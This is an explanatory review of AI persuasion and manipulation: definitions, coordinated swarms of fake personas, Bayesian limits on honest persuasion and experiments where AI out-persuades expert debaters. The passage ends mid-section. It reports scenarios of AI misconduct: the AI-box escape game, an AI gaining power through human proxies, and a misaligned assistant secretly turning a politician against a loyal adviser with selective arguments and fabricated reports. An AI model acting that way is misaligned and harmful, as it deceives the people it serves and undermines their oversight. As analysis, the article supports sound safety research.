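# AI manipulation of human behaviour: one superhuman persuader compared with many interacting agents

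## What counts as persuasion, manipulation, a swarm and an ecology

Artificial intelligence (AI) could change what people believe and do on a large scale in two ways. A single system could argue, charm or deceive better than any human, or the combined presence of many systems could change what people take to be normal, agreed or true.

Suppose a city official is about to approve a new tram line, and somebody wants to stop it. In one version, the official asks an AI assistant for help with the briefing paper. Over an afternoon, the assistant brings up the cost overruns of other tram projects, answers every objection and compliments the official's caution. By evening the official has shelved the plan. In the other version, a thousand accounts on local forums complain about trams, each in different words, but nobody argues with the official. Each account has a name, a neighbourhood and several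 months of posts about dogs and parking. The official concludes that the city hates the idea and shelves the plan.

Both versions rest on the same technology. A language model is a program that has learned to continue a piece of writing from a very large body of text. Further training turns it into a chatbot that answers questions and follows instructions. An AI agent is a language model with added software for memory, planning and action, so that it can work towards a goal over many steps without a person approving each one. For example, it can open an account, post a message, read the replies and post again the next day.

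### Persuasion and its neighbours

Persuasion, in the narrow sense, means changing someone's beliefs or actions by giving reasons that the person can inspect and reject. Manipulation means changing them by deceiving the person or exploiting weaknesses in their judgement. Deception, which means causing a false belief on purpose, is one form of manipulation. Another is working up someone's guilt, which need not involve a false belief. Coercion and inducement change the person's options instead. Coercion attaches a threat to one of them, and inducement attaches a payment. The philosopher Joseph Raz, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), wrote that manipulation leaves the options alone and "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". Giving an official a sourced list of tram overruns is persuasion, and inventing an overrun is deception.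 Threatening to leak the official's emails is coercion, and offering the official a well-paid job with the bus company is inducement.

Some writers use these words differently. Linch, a writer at the research organisation Forethought, defines "persuasion" broadly. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) applies it to mass persuasion, relationship-building, attention hijacking and outright deception, and the later essay *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (2026) excludes only unskilled coercion and unskilled financial inducement. This breadth suits Linch's purpose of estimating how far AI could steer people, since successful lies steer people as far as honest arguments do. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, objects that people too easily conflate persuasion with manipulation, which is quite different. *A Mechanism-Based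 Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) takes a middle position, using "persuasion" for both rational persuasion and manipulation but not for threats. A headline about AI "persuading" people can therefore mean that it gave them good arguments or that it lied to them. Simon's narrow usage makes that difference clear, and "influence" can then serve as the general word for any directed effect on belief or behaviour.

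The boundary between persuasion and manipulation is still blurry. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who, in the same conversation and for the same end, cites the proven health benefits of exercise and shames the client's body. Philosophers have tried to find one feature that all manipulation shares, but each candidate has counterexamples. A definition that requires manipulation to be hidden excludes nagging, which most people would call manipulative, and one that covers every non-rational appeal includes graphic photographs on cigarette packets. The definition above, deception or the exploitation of a weakness, is close to one that Joel Rudinow proposed in 1978. It fits the examples better than its rivals do, but it doesn't explain what deception and exploiting a weakness have in common.

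The distinction is hardest to apply when the facts are true but selective. Every figure the assistant quotes about overruns may be correct and checkable. If the official knows that the tram's opponents supplied the assistant, and so knows to look for the other side, the exchange is persuasion. But if the official takes the assistant for a neutral adviser, and it leaves out all the projects that came in under budget, it deceives the official into a false belief about trams without stating anything false. Whether an exchange is persuasion or deception depends on the role the speaker appears to have, so a transcript alone may not settle it.

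A similar distinction applies to flattery. Praising a memo as well argued gives the official information if the praise is accurate. Praise that leaves the official wanting to please the assistant works on a desire for approval and gives no reason to oppose trams. An AI's flattery may not be part of a plan. Linch classifies sycophancy, a chatbot's trained habit of telling users what they like to hear, as "metastrategic" influence because training selected the habit, so it didn't have to be chosen in the particular conversation.

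A recommendation feed, the software that picks the next video or post, is stranger still, because it makes no claims. Its operators often tune it to keep people watching. In *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside (2023) define AI persuasion as any case where an AI system changes its users' beliefs. They deliberately leave out intent, since a system can change beliefs in ways its designers never wanted. They cite a simulation in which a feed shifted the preferences of simulated users, but add that it remains unclear whether real feeds do this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out several positions on whether software without intentions can manipulate anyone. One drops the requirement of intent, another keeps it and concludes that the software does not manipulate, and another faults designers who took too little care over how their system would affect people. The last seems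 the most useful. A company that tries out thousands of layouts and keeps whichever holds attention, without asking how it does so, has manipulated people into watching. If their politics drift as well, that is a by-product nobody directed, but it may still matter a great deal.

### One persuader, a swarm, an ecology

The tram accounts and the tram assistant differ in more than technique. The main cases vary in how many identities the person meets, whether the systems behind those identities share an aim, and whether anyone intends the effect.

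| | Identities the person meets | Common aim | Does anyone intend the effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single persuader | One | One system, one aim | Usually |
| Swarm | Many, apparently independent | Yes | Yes |
| Ecology of agents | Many | No | No |

A single persuader is one AI system that pursues one aim through direct contact with a person. It is still a single persuader if ten million people use it, because each of them interacts with only that system. Its influence can be honest or dishonest.

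A swarm consists of many AI agents with lasting identities that coordinate towards a shared aim while appearing independent. It produces synthetic consensus, the false appearance that many independent people agree. A swarm can hardly be honest, because even if every post about trams is accurate, the thousand neighbours who seem to have written them do not exist, and the posts persuade by how many people seem to agree. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest early definition. It requires that the agents keep persistent identities and memory, coordinate while varying tone and content, adapt in real time to how people respond, run with minimal human oversight, and be able to work across platforms.

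Much that passes for a swarm fails this test. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, rule out a mere flood of AI-written political text, and also a set of fake accounts that repost central messages on a fixed schedule. They arrange the possibilities on a ladder:

1. People use AI to write, translate or vary their messages.
2. Many synthetic personas post aligned material, but people still direct them.
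3. Agents adjust messages and targets to the response they get, with less supervision.
4. Agents also revise the campaign's intermediate goals and redistribute the work among themselves.

The thousand tram accounts could be at any of these levels, and they would look the same to the official. Schroeder and Lutscher's team found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. They expect mixed operations to come first, with humans setting the strategy and AI doing the drafting.

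An ecology of agents consists of many AI agents with different owners and aims, whose interactions affect people without any common plan. Suppose the official's assistant, a newspaper's summarising tool and the residents' own chatbots all happen to describe trams in terms of cost. Cost then becomes what everyone talks about, even though nobody lied or wanted the tram stopped. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a small effect of this type in the laboratory. Members of mixed groups of people and AI agents repeatedly paired off at random to describe an abstract shape. Groups with few agents settled on words such as "rabbit" and "sit", whereas groups that were three-quarters agents settled on "triangle" and "square". The agents had no campaign to run, so the experiment shows influence without a plan. However, they all ran on the same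 model, so it does not reproduce the variety of owners and aims in a real ecology.

Real systems will fall between these categories. For example, a popular assistant with a slant that its makers never noticed is a single system, like a persuader, but its influence is unintended, as in an ecology. The questions are still worth asking about such an assistant because the remedies differ. A company can retrain one assistant and a platform can remove a swarm's accounts, but an ecology has no operator to stop.

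### How to read a persuasive effect

Most measurements in this field come from randomised experiments. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to a treatment group, which is exposed to the persuader, or a control group, which is not. Random assignment should make the groups alike on average in everything except the treatment, so a difference in their attitudes afterwards shows what the treatment did. Participants typically rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, and the persuasive effect is the treatment group's average minus the control group's. If those who talked to a chatbot average 58 and the controls average 50, the effect is eight points.

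The size of a measured persuasive effect depends partly on what the control group did. *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a series of experiments with over 76,000 participants, 19 models and more than 700 political issues. According to the press report *Researchers find what makes AI chatbots politically persuasive*, the controls talked to the same models about the same issues, but the models were not instructed to persuade. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) instead gave their controls a set of information cards that were themselves slanted towards one side. A result of zero in that design would mean that the chatbot moved people no further than the slanted cards did, not that it had no influence. Akbulut and colleagues also measured behaviour separately, by asking participants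 for a commitment in principle and then for one involving money. Although they study manipulation, they call their outcome "persuasive efficacy" because no one can tell from a shift on the scale whether a sound argument or a trick produced it.

Simon puts the average effect in the Institute's research at around ten points, and compares it to a drinker who walks into a bar mildly opposed to beer, talks to the barman, and leaves lukewarm about beer but still preferring white wine. The drinker's attitude has changed, but not enough to change the order. For the same reason, a five-point shift on an attitude scale is not the same as a shift of five per cent of votes. In a simple model, people vote for a proposal when their attitude is above 50, and a conversation raises the attitude of everyone who has it by exactly five points. Only people who started between 45 and 50 change their votes. If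 they make up two per cent of voters, two per cent switch.

That figure assumes that every voter has the conversation. If reach, the share of the target population that the influence gets to, is one in ten, the change falls to 0.2 per cent of the electorate. If persistence, the share of the effect that remains weeks or months later, is also one half, the change falls to roughly 0.1 per cent. These numbers are invented, and different ones could give a larger change. A five-point average doesn't show how the shift is spread across people. If one person in twenty swings from 0 to 100 and nobody else moves, the average is still five points, but five per cent of those reached change sides.

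### Early versions of the idea

In 2002 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky tested the suggestion that people could keep a dangerous AI safe by confining it to a computer and only talking to it. He played the AI over a text chat, and a volunteer who was sure they could refuse to let it out played the gatekeeper. The first two gatekeepers let the "AI" out. Yudkowsky never released the transcripts, and no AI took part, so these AI-box experiments show at most what one determined human could persuade a few willing opponents to do.

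In a 2020 post, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo shifted the question from a captive machine to persuasion tools used by people. These included systems that analyse audiences, feeds that choose what people read, chatbots retrained to promote a view, and "coaches" that suggest the next line to a human persuader. Kokotajlo expected slow progress and only a moderate decline in public reasoning, but thought that such tools could leave the world with fewer and more powerful ideologies. Kokotajlo gave a five per cent chance that the problem would be more important than AI alignment, the task of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

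The following year, in *Risks from AI persuasion*, Beth Barnes defined "highly competent persuasion" by its effect on a person who knows the AI may be lying. After talking to it for as long as they like, the person has about a 50 per cent chance of trusting it above all other sources for the next few days. Barnes gave a 15 per cent chance that this would become technically possible, with something like $100 million of dedicated effort, at least a year before AI capable of long-range strategic planning. Barnes gave 30 per cent each to a companion that sways opinions about as much as a charismatic partner and an assistant that people trust over their friends, but called the figures "very made-up numbers". Barnes also mentions the AI-box experiments as a hint of what is possible, but cautions that their set-up may not carry over to ordinary life.

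In October 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that he expected AI to be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. The same year, Burtell and Woodside warned that automation could cheaply supply large numbers of impersonators to make an idea look popular. Schroeder and Cha's team described the swarm two years later.

Part of Altman's forecast now has experimental support. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) report in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that leading AI systems beat expert human persuaders in conversation. But superhuman persuasion usually means influence clearly stronger than that of the best humans on several important dimensions. Linch thinks AI may well reach that level soon, but still places today's systems within the human range.

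## What superhuman persuasion would mean and where its limits might lie

People who have read the same experiments disagree about whether AI is already superhuman at persuasion. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) calls leading AI systems superhuman "on paper" because they beat champion debaters and professional canvassers in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. Linch accepts those results but still thinks AI falls short of superhuman persuasion. Much of the disagreement is about how good a persuader has to be to count as superhuman.

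### Scales of persuasive ability

Linch sorts persuaders into four tiers. The lowest is the median human, followed by the median professional at their own job, such as a salesperson or a diplomat. The third tier, peak human, includes people like Zhou Enlai at diplomacy and Bill Clinton in face-to-face political talk, and the superhuman tier begins above them.

In October 2026, Linch rated AI's persuasive ability between that of the median human and the median professional, counting every kind of influence from debating to founding a religion. By December, Linch rated AI between professional and peak human in laboratory conversations, but still between the median human and the professional in the world at large. Linch believes AI can go well past the human peak, and pictures the result as a better politician or diplomat, not a hypnotist. On this view, superhuman persuasion does not require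 "cognitive exploits", which are inputs that hijack a person's thinking as malicious code hijacks a program.

A longer scale, from an online forum post, does include the hypnotist and goes further. Its levels only roughly match Linch's tiers.

| Level | What the persuader can do | Nearest of Linch's tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Subhuman | Persuade less well than a friend or a reasonably good salesperson | Below or near the median human |
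| Ordinary human | Match a friend who badly wants something, or the best car dealer in town | Median professional |
| Charismatic leader | Give some people entirely new goals, as the most persuasive people in history did | Peak human |
| Tailored charismatic leader | Do the same to very many people at once, with a different approach for each | Superhuman |
| Truly hypnotic | Get people to do some things they never normally would, by means nobody understands | Beyond what Linch requires |
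| Arbitrary control | Make a person do anything their body is capable of | Beyond what Linch requires |

The post's author thinks that AI has already reached the lowest level, and would be surprised if anything above the tailored charismatic leader were possible. The two writers therefore disagree less than their terms suggest, because Linch's superhuman tier doesn't depend on the two levels that the other author doubts. The tailored leader need not affect any one person more strongly than a human leader would, since its extra power comes from influencing a great many people towards one goal. But the post's author notes that advertisers and religions already divide their audiences into groups, and that people may not differ enough for tailoring beyond a hundred or so profiles to add much.

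*What parasitic AI might tell us about LLMs persuasion* sets a much lower standard, calling an AI "nearly superhuman" at a skill if it is faster than 99 per cent of people and more accurate than 80 per cent. One person in five could be more accurate than such a system, and a chatbot meets the speed requirement almost automatically.

### Four steps to very strong persuasion

The case for expecting very strong persuasion from AI has four premises:

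1. Persuasion is a cognitive skill, so a more intelligent persuader is a better one.
2. The best human persuaders are well short of the best possible.
3. AI systems can overtake them.
4. A persuader far better than any human could largely control what people do.

Plenty of successful persuasion owes little to intelligence. Rasputin influenced the Russian imperial couple largely because they believed he could heal their sick son. A car dealer can offer a test drive and an employer can offer a salary, whereas a chatbot without money or a body can offer only words. Once a salesperson is competent, finding the right customers and making many attempts may matter more than talent. If so, persuasion has a low ceiling, above which greater intelligence gives little further advantage.

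Some people do seem to have had an exceptional gift for persuasion, such as Lyndon Johnson as Robert Caro's biography portrays him. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) points out that, across generations of AI models, those that translate best also write the best sonnets and forecast political events best, often without training aimed at those skills. AI persuasion will therefore probably improve along with other skills, but this evidence doesn't show how much room there is for improvement. Skill at noughts and crosses, for example, also improves with intelligence, but only until the player never loses.

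Humans may also already be near the maximum of persuasive ability. A reader's comment under the post *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that persuading others has long affected reproductive success, so evolution should have tuned the human mind much more finely for persuasion than for mathematics. The commenter concludes that superhuman mathematics will probably come long before superhuman persuasion, but then expresses doubt because language models already persuade rather well.

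This argument gives more reason to expect superhuman persuasion to arrive late than to think it impossible. Evolution shaped the human brain, but each brain learns from only one lifetime, and most people spend very little of it practising persuasion. Nor can anyone read everything a stranger has ever written before first speaking to them. A system could also surpass the best human persuaders without discovering anything new. Some listeners yield to a salesperson, others to a preacher or a patient friend, so a system that matched the best-suited human for each listener would outperform every individual human overall.

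The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that people evolved to be vigilant listeners. They check claims against what they already believe and weigh the speaker's competence and motives, which makes them much harder to fool than is commonly thought. *Risks from AI persuasion* similarly does not expect short conversations with parties that people don't trust to change important actions easily. But it also points out that personal attention is scarce. Friends and partners probably sway people far more than advertisements do, and an AI could spend as many hours with someone as a partner does. Vigilance is a good reason to doubt that a stranger could win someone over in five minutes, but it offers less protection against an assistant that has been right about most things for two years.

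Whether AI can overtake the best human persuaders depends partly on where AI ability in general levels off. Alexander grants that progress will level off eventually, but sees no compelling reason for it to do so just below human ability. Alexander is answering the psychologist Steven Pinker, who objected that any intelligent system is good at some problems and not others, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Pinker's objection has some force for persuasion, where experiments give slow and noisy results. A chess program knows at the end of each game whether it has won, but a persuader may wait months to learn whether the official in the tram example changed their mind or was just being polite, and may never find out which sentence persuaded them. Tadepalli therefore treats persuasion as a test of whether AI's progress on tasks with checkable answers carries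 over to "fuzzy" ones.

There are ways round the shortage of feedback. AI companies hold vast records of conversations, including some in which a user says the chatbot has changed their mind. Another commenter under *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* suggests simulating the listener, trying many arguments on the simulation and keeping whichever works best. How well this would work depends on how closely the simulation resembles the person, because arguments that persuade a poor simulation might not persuade the person.

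The step from greater skill to control is the weakest in the argument. The economist Bryan Caplan is confident that the greatest intelligence in the universe could not find ten words that would make him kill himself. Intelligence can't always make up for a lack of available moves. A superhuman chess program that starts with half its pieces will lose to a mediocre player, and a persuader limited to 500 words of text may also have too few options to succeed.

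A forum user, trevor1, claims nearly the opposite, that some combination of about 50 to 200 words would convince more than 30 per cent of people that the welfare of wild animals is really important, and that a superintelligence could write it. Neither claim is backed by an experiment, and both could be true. A reader gives up almost nothing by caring about wild animals, whereas Caplan's ten words would have to overcome his strongest motive. How much the persuader asks someone to give up probably matters at least as much as the number of words.

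Researchers can construct "adversarial examples", inputs that look innocent but make an AI model produce a chosen output. Some people imagine that brains have similar flaws, so that the right input would bypass a person's motives altogether. But finding such an input usually takes detailed access to the model's internal numbers. Nobody has that kind of access to a brain, and a conversation may carry too little information to reveal what a persuader would need to know or to deliver the controlling input. The brain may also be like the weather, where small errors in measurement soon ruin a forecast. This is a strong objection to arbitrary control but a much weaker one to ordinary influence. A forecaster can predict that next November will be wetter than July without knowing which days it will rain, and a persuader often needs only to make a choice more likely.

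Vincent Ginis, a professor at VUB in Brussels, sees another flaw in the comparison with hacking. Software has an intended function, so it is clear when someone has subverted it, but human thinking has no intended function to check against, and a manipulated person may never notice.

Part of the dispute is about what counts as persuasion. One passage in the discussion around *my brush with superhuman persuasion*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says it "seems trivial" that AI will become vastly superhuman at persuasion, because it can find out everyone's secrets, fears and desires and work out what will make them "fold". But threatening to reveal a secret is coercion, and it would work even for a clumsy speaker. Someone can doubt that talk alone could control people and still accept that blackmail and bribery sometimes can.

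### The most that honest evidence can do

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) worked out exactly how far a speaker can move a listener who is perfectly rational and knows what the speaker wants. In their example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and considers both mistakes equally bad, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. Both start with a 0.3 probability of guilt, called the prior.

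The prosecutor decides whom to call, which forensic tests to run, and what to ask the expert. The judge knows these choices, and the law requires the prosecutor to report the results truthfully and in full.

If he investigates nothing, the judge always acquits. If he runs a perfect test, she convicts the guilty 30 per cent. He does best with a test that always comes out "guilty" for a guilty defendant and also comes out "guilty" for three innocent defendants in every seven. For 100 defendants, the results look like this:

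| Test result | Actually guilty | Actually innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Guilty" | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| "Innocent" | 0 | 40 | 40 |

After a "guilty" result, the judge knows the chance of guilt is 30 in 60. That just reaches her threshold, so she convicts all 60 defendants, even though she knows that half of them are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the test to get as many convictions as possible.

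He cannot do any better, and the reason is short. A rational person's belief after seeing the evidence must, on average, equal the belief they held before. Otherwise they could predict which way they were about to change their mind, and should have changed it already. Call the share of convictions *q*. In those cases the judge's belief in guilt is at least 0.5, and in the others it is at least 0. The average is therefore at least 0.5 × *q*, and it has to equal 0.3:

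0.5 × *q* ≤ 0.3, so *q* ≤ 0.6

By the same reasoning, the most the prosecutor can achieve is *q* = *p*/*t* for any prior *p* below the threshold *t*.

This formula doesn't include the persuader's intelligence or eloquence. A far more intelligent prosecutor would still get 60 convictions in 100, and spreading the case over many hearings wouldn't help, because the average belief would still have to equal the prior of 0.3. The limit is lower for claims the listener initially thinks are unlikely. With a prior of 0.01 and a threshold of 0.5, the listener is persuaded in at most 2% of cases.

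A more demanding judge also lowers the limit. With a threshold of 0.9, the prosecutor can win one case in three, hardly more than the 30 per cent he would win with a perfect test. Matthew Robertson studied a judge who gives more weight to a wrongful conviction than to a just verdict, and found that the prosecutor gains from persuasion even when this aversion is extreme, provided he does not underestimate it.

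The prosecutor also needs to know the judge's starting belief. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) drops the assumption that he does. If he uses the test above but the judge starts from 0.25, a "guilty" result raises her belief only to about 0.44, and she acquits everyone. Knowing exactly what someone believes is therefore one way an AI could have a real advantage in persuading even a rational listener, because it could give them just enough evidence to change their decision.

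### When the limit fails

The limit depends on very demanding assumptions about the listener. Little (2023), an overview of formal models of persuasion, describes a listener who understands the speaker's strategy and updates beliefs by Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence.

If a judge forgets that the prosecutor chose the test and treats every "guilty" result as proof, the prosecutor can pick a test that comes out "guilty" for everybody, report each result truthfully, and win every case. The judge's average belief in guilt then rises from 0.3 to 1, which could never happen to a rational judge. The limit also fails for a less naive judge. If she thinks the test wrongly accuses one innocent person in ten, when it actually accuses all of them, a "guilty" result raises her estimate to about 0.81, and the prosecutor still wins every case.

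Being free to lie can make a persuader less persuasive. Suppose the prosecutor can announce any result he likes, and the judge knows it. He would announce "guilty" every time, so she would learn nothing from the announcement and would always acquit. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) uses the same example to explain why a prosecutor values commitment, which means being bound in advance to report according to a fixed procedure.

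Most real persuaders are somewhere in between. Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022), in *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*, analyse a speaker who commissions an honest report but sometimes gets to tamper with it in secret. The listener knows how often this happens, but not whether it has happened this time. In their model, the prosecutor can still win 60 per cent of his cases as long as the investigation is honest at least four times in seven, because he can commission a more accurate test to make up for the tampering. At exactly four in seven, the official test has to be perfect, because tampering alone already produces a "guilty" result for three in seven innocent defendants. If the investigation is honest any less often, a "guilty" result no longer persuades the judge, and the prosecutor wins no convictions.

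Lipnowski and colleagues prove that whenever a speaker could gain from persuasion, a collapse like this occurs at some prior and some level of credibility. They also find that distrust can benefit the listener. In their example, a government uses a central bank's report to attract investment from a firm. When the probability that the bank is independent falls from 1 to 2/3, the government has to commission a more informative report, and the firm's expected profit rises from 1/4 to 1/3.

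Secretly repeating a test until it gives the desired result has a similar effect. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) shows that a speaker who is not bound in advance still can't exceed the limit, but can reach it under some conditions. If the listener suspects that the speaker ran several tests, each favourable result has to be stronger evidence to be as persuasive.

So a liar can beat the limit only if the listener misjudges how often he lies. People learn that mostly from experience, which is limited. In *Frequentist Persuasion* (2025), the judge estimates the prosecutor's honesty from a sample of past cases, and the prosecutor decides how often to lie knowing this. The judge does best with a sample of some finite size, so a longer record doesn't always protect her better. *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) moves the prosecutor's game into ordinary language and describes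 a strategy in which the prosecutor openly concedes when a defendant is clearly innocent. The judge then trusts him more the next time he asks for a conviction.

Kamenica and Gentzkow also rule out anything that changes what the judge gains or loses by her decision. This excludes bribes, threats and much of what friends and charmers do, since an official who wants to please an assistant gains something by agreeing with it, whatever the evidence on trams. The formula is best read as a limit on what honest evidence can do to a careful listener. Experiments are needed to measure how far real people fall short of that listener.

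### Whether a small advantage would be enough

The upper levels of the scales may not matter much if a modest advantage is enough for an AI to gain power. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that an AI seeking power could work through human proxies. The AI would pick a number of ambitious people, help them rise, and put more effort into those who made progress. Lenin, Hitler and Bonaparte took over states with human abilities, so the post argues that an AI slightly better than they were should be able to help someone do it again. It names the heads of AI companies as the most obvious first targets, because almost a billion people talk to their products, which also write code that runs nearly everywhere.

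The post grew out of an argument between its author and a friend, who thought that the market for power is mostly efficient. Many rivals are already looking for any way to gain power, so the easy routes are gone. The friend also argued that while a computer can be hacked in a moment, people in a society notice strange events, grow suspicious and push back. The author replies that revolutions still happen. Lenin failed for years until a war made his revolution possible, and an AI could also wait for a crisis or help bring one about.

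The historical examples of dictators leave out everyone who tried and failed, so they show that such a rise is possible, but not that a skilled adviser could reliably bring one about. The portfolio is meant to solve this by making many attempts, but that works only if the people involved in the failed attempts stay quiet. Every abandoned proxy knows what the AI offered them, and if a few of them talked to journalists, they would start the reaction that the friend predicts.

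A small advantage in persuasion is worth most when only one person has it, but rivals would have AI as well. One reader of the post expects more people to compete if everyone gets the same help, which could spread power more evenly. Another replies that a small group with the most expensive machines might get far ahead.

Another reader asks what an AI would do with power if it still needed people to run the world. Someone replies in the comments that it would convince everyone that AI was safe and get them to build the robots it lacked.

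*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* considers AI systems that outperform people at every remote job, and assumes that they are trying to make people believe particular falsehoods. The post does not claim that these systems could persuade anyone that 1 + 1 = 3. It argues that they probably wouldn't need to, because making mildly strange claims believable would be enough.

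Its example is a busy politician whose AI assistant is working to make them distrust a loyal adviser of many years. The assistant raises the matter in its usual helpful tone. Over the following month, the chief of staff remarks that the adviser has hardly been at work, and a think-tank report fabricated by an AI makes the adviser's foreign policy advice look poor. Emails from constituents, some real and some synthetic, demand action on the issue that the adviser said to ignore. When the politician asks for arguments in the adviser's defence, the assistant gives the weakest ones it can find. The politician also trusts the assistant a lot, because they once dismissed its warning about an infrastructure bill and the state ended up spending $40 million on emergency repairs.

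An example with invented numbers shows why this could work where an honest prosecutor would fail. Suppose that one adviser in twenty is disloyal, and that the politician dismisses any adviser who is more likely disloyal than not. By the formula above, honest evidence could lead to the dismissal of at most one adviser in ten. Now suppose that six sources accuse an adviser, and that each accusation is three times as likely if the adviser is disloyal. If the sources are independent, the probability of disloyalty rises from 5 per cent to about 97 per cent. If all six trace back to the same AI, they are worth no more than one source, and the probability is about 14 per cent. A politician who doesn't know that the sources share an origin can reason correctly from the evidence and still reach the wrong conclusion.

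The post answers three objections. One is that governments will adopt AI too slowly for this to happen, and the post replies that military networks and legislative staff already use it. Another is that people stubbornly resist beliefs they don't benefit from holding. The post replies that people benefit greatly from believing an assistant that is usually right, and that nothing distinguishes the lie from the hundreds of useful truths around it. This is its best point, because it explains why the politician would never start checking.

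The last objection is that the truth will come out, since the adviser will protest and other AI systems may expose the lie. The post argues that history is discouraging here, citing how long tobacco executives maintained that smoking was safe. The example also partly supports the objection, because the truth about smoking was eventually accepted, though far too late for many smokers. A dismissed adviser may not have decades to wait. A second AI system could help sooner if it had its own evidence and a reason to speak up, but the politician would also have to slow down and hear both sides while competitors who trusted their assistants moved ahead.

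## How well AI changes minds by argument

Honest evidence can change a perfectly careful listener's views only by a limited amount, but real listeners are less careful. Experiments in which an AI argues with people show how much their views change.

Early studies found AI about as persuasive as humans. Stanford HAI's *AI’s Powers of Political Persuasion* (2023) describes an experiment in which thousands of people read short texts on subjects such as gun control and a carbon tax, some written by the language model GPT-3 and some by humans. GPT-3's texts moved readers by a few points on a 0 to 100 scale, about as much as the human ones did. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 meta-analysis by Huang and Wang, which combined earlier studies and found AI no more persuasive than humans on average. Hackenburg's team then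 tested newer models against much stronger human persuaders and found the models more persuasive.

### AI against canvassers and champion debaters

The team ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners from an online survey platform. In three of the experiments, a listener rated a position on British policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader, and rated the position again. Software randomly chose an AI or a human as the persuader, and nobody told the listener which. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. A typical persuasive conversation lasted 14 minutes, with six messages from each side. The AI persuaders, which included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had instructions to rely on information.

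Ordinary online workers served as the human baseline. To find better persuaders, the researchers held a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants and recruited 87 of the top performers. They also hired 56 debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters voted on the topics, which the other groups also had to use. The researchers also used canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held some 10,000 persuasive conversations. Tournament winners and debaters earned a bonus for each conversation, and the bonus was larger the better they did relative to the AI.

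| Human persuaders | Preparation | Pay | Persuasive effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | None | £12 an hour, £10 for the best tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | Three hours of live practice | £24 an hour, about £8 per conversation, prizes up to £1,000 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Seven days' notice of the topics | £140 an hour, prizes up to £1,000 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
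| 56 elite debaters | Three weeks' notice, eight hours of paid research, live practice | £30 an hour, about £8.50 per conversation, prizes up to £1,000 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI's effect was about 13 points, 4.6 points more than the debaters'. The sample is large enough to put that difference fairly safely between 3.1 and 6.1 points. The debaters, who had years of competition experience and a day of paid research, were 3.6 points ahead of random online workers.

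A few people could be far more persuasive than the average, so Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each person's effect. The highest estimate was 9.9 points, for a debater, four points below the AI. Most persuaders held only ten or twenty conversations, and the statistical model pulls such uncertain estimates towards the group's average, which would also understate the effect of an exceptional persuader. They therefore repeated the comparison without that adjustment. Three of 318 estimates then exceeded the AI's by a margin that would normally count as statistically significant, but chance alone could have produced about 16.

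The AI led on all ten topics, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Among listeners who began by opposing the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the various groups of humans. Those who switched crossed the midpoint of the scale, so their change of attitude could matter in a vote, unlike a shift that leaves someone on the same side.

In 71 per cent of conversations with a human persuader, the persuader reported relying more on stories, shared values or careful listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the factual ones, and the AI outperformed them by six points, so its advantage did not come from every human choosing the wrong style.

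No salespeople, negotiators or politicians took part, and the persuaders were strangers to their listeners. So although AI was more persuasive than several kinds of professional in typed conversation, the results don't show how it would compare with someone like Bill Clinton speaking in person, or with a friend the listener has trusted for years.

### What length and speed contribute

Debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. Older models already produced more text than human persuaders in the same amount of time. UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan* (2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 wrote eight sentences for every two by a human persuader, although the humans were better at asking questions about the other person.

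To test how much throughput mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI wait about 92 seconds before each reply and adjusted its instructions daily until its messages were about as long as the debaters'. They compared this slowed AI with 43 of the debaters, who had returned for eight hours of coaching. The debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, reread their old conversations with a note of how far each listener's opinion had moved, and see what the AI would have written at any point.

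Coaching led the debaters to write longer messages and make 54 per cent more factual claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only one point, which may have been chance. The AI at full speed still beat them by 4.1 points. The estimated difference between the coached debaters and the slowed AI was 0.0 points, with a plausible range from −1.7 to +1.6.

Chance decided which listeners met the slowed AI, so the slowing itself must have caused the loss of about four points. Hackenburg and colleagues propose that it did so by reducing claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation. The reasoning goes like this:

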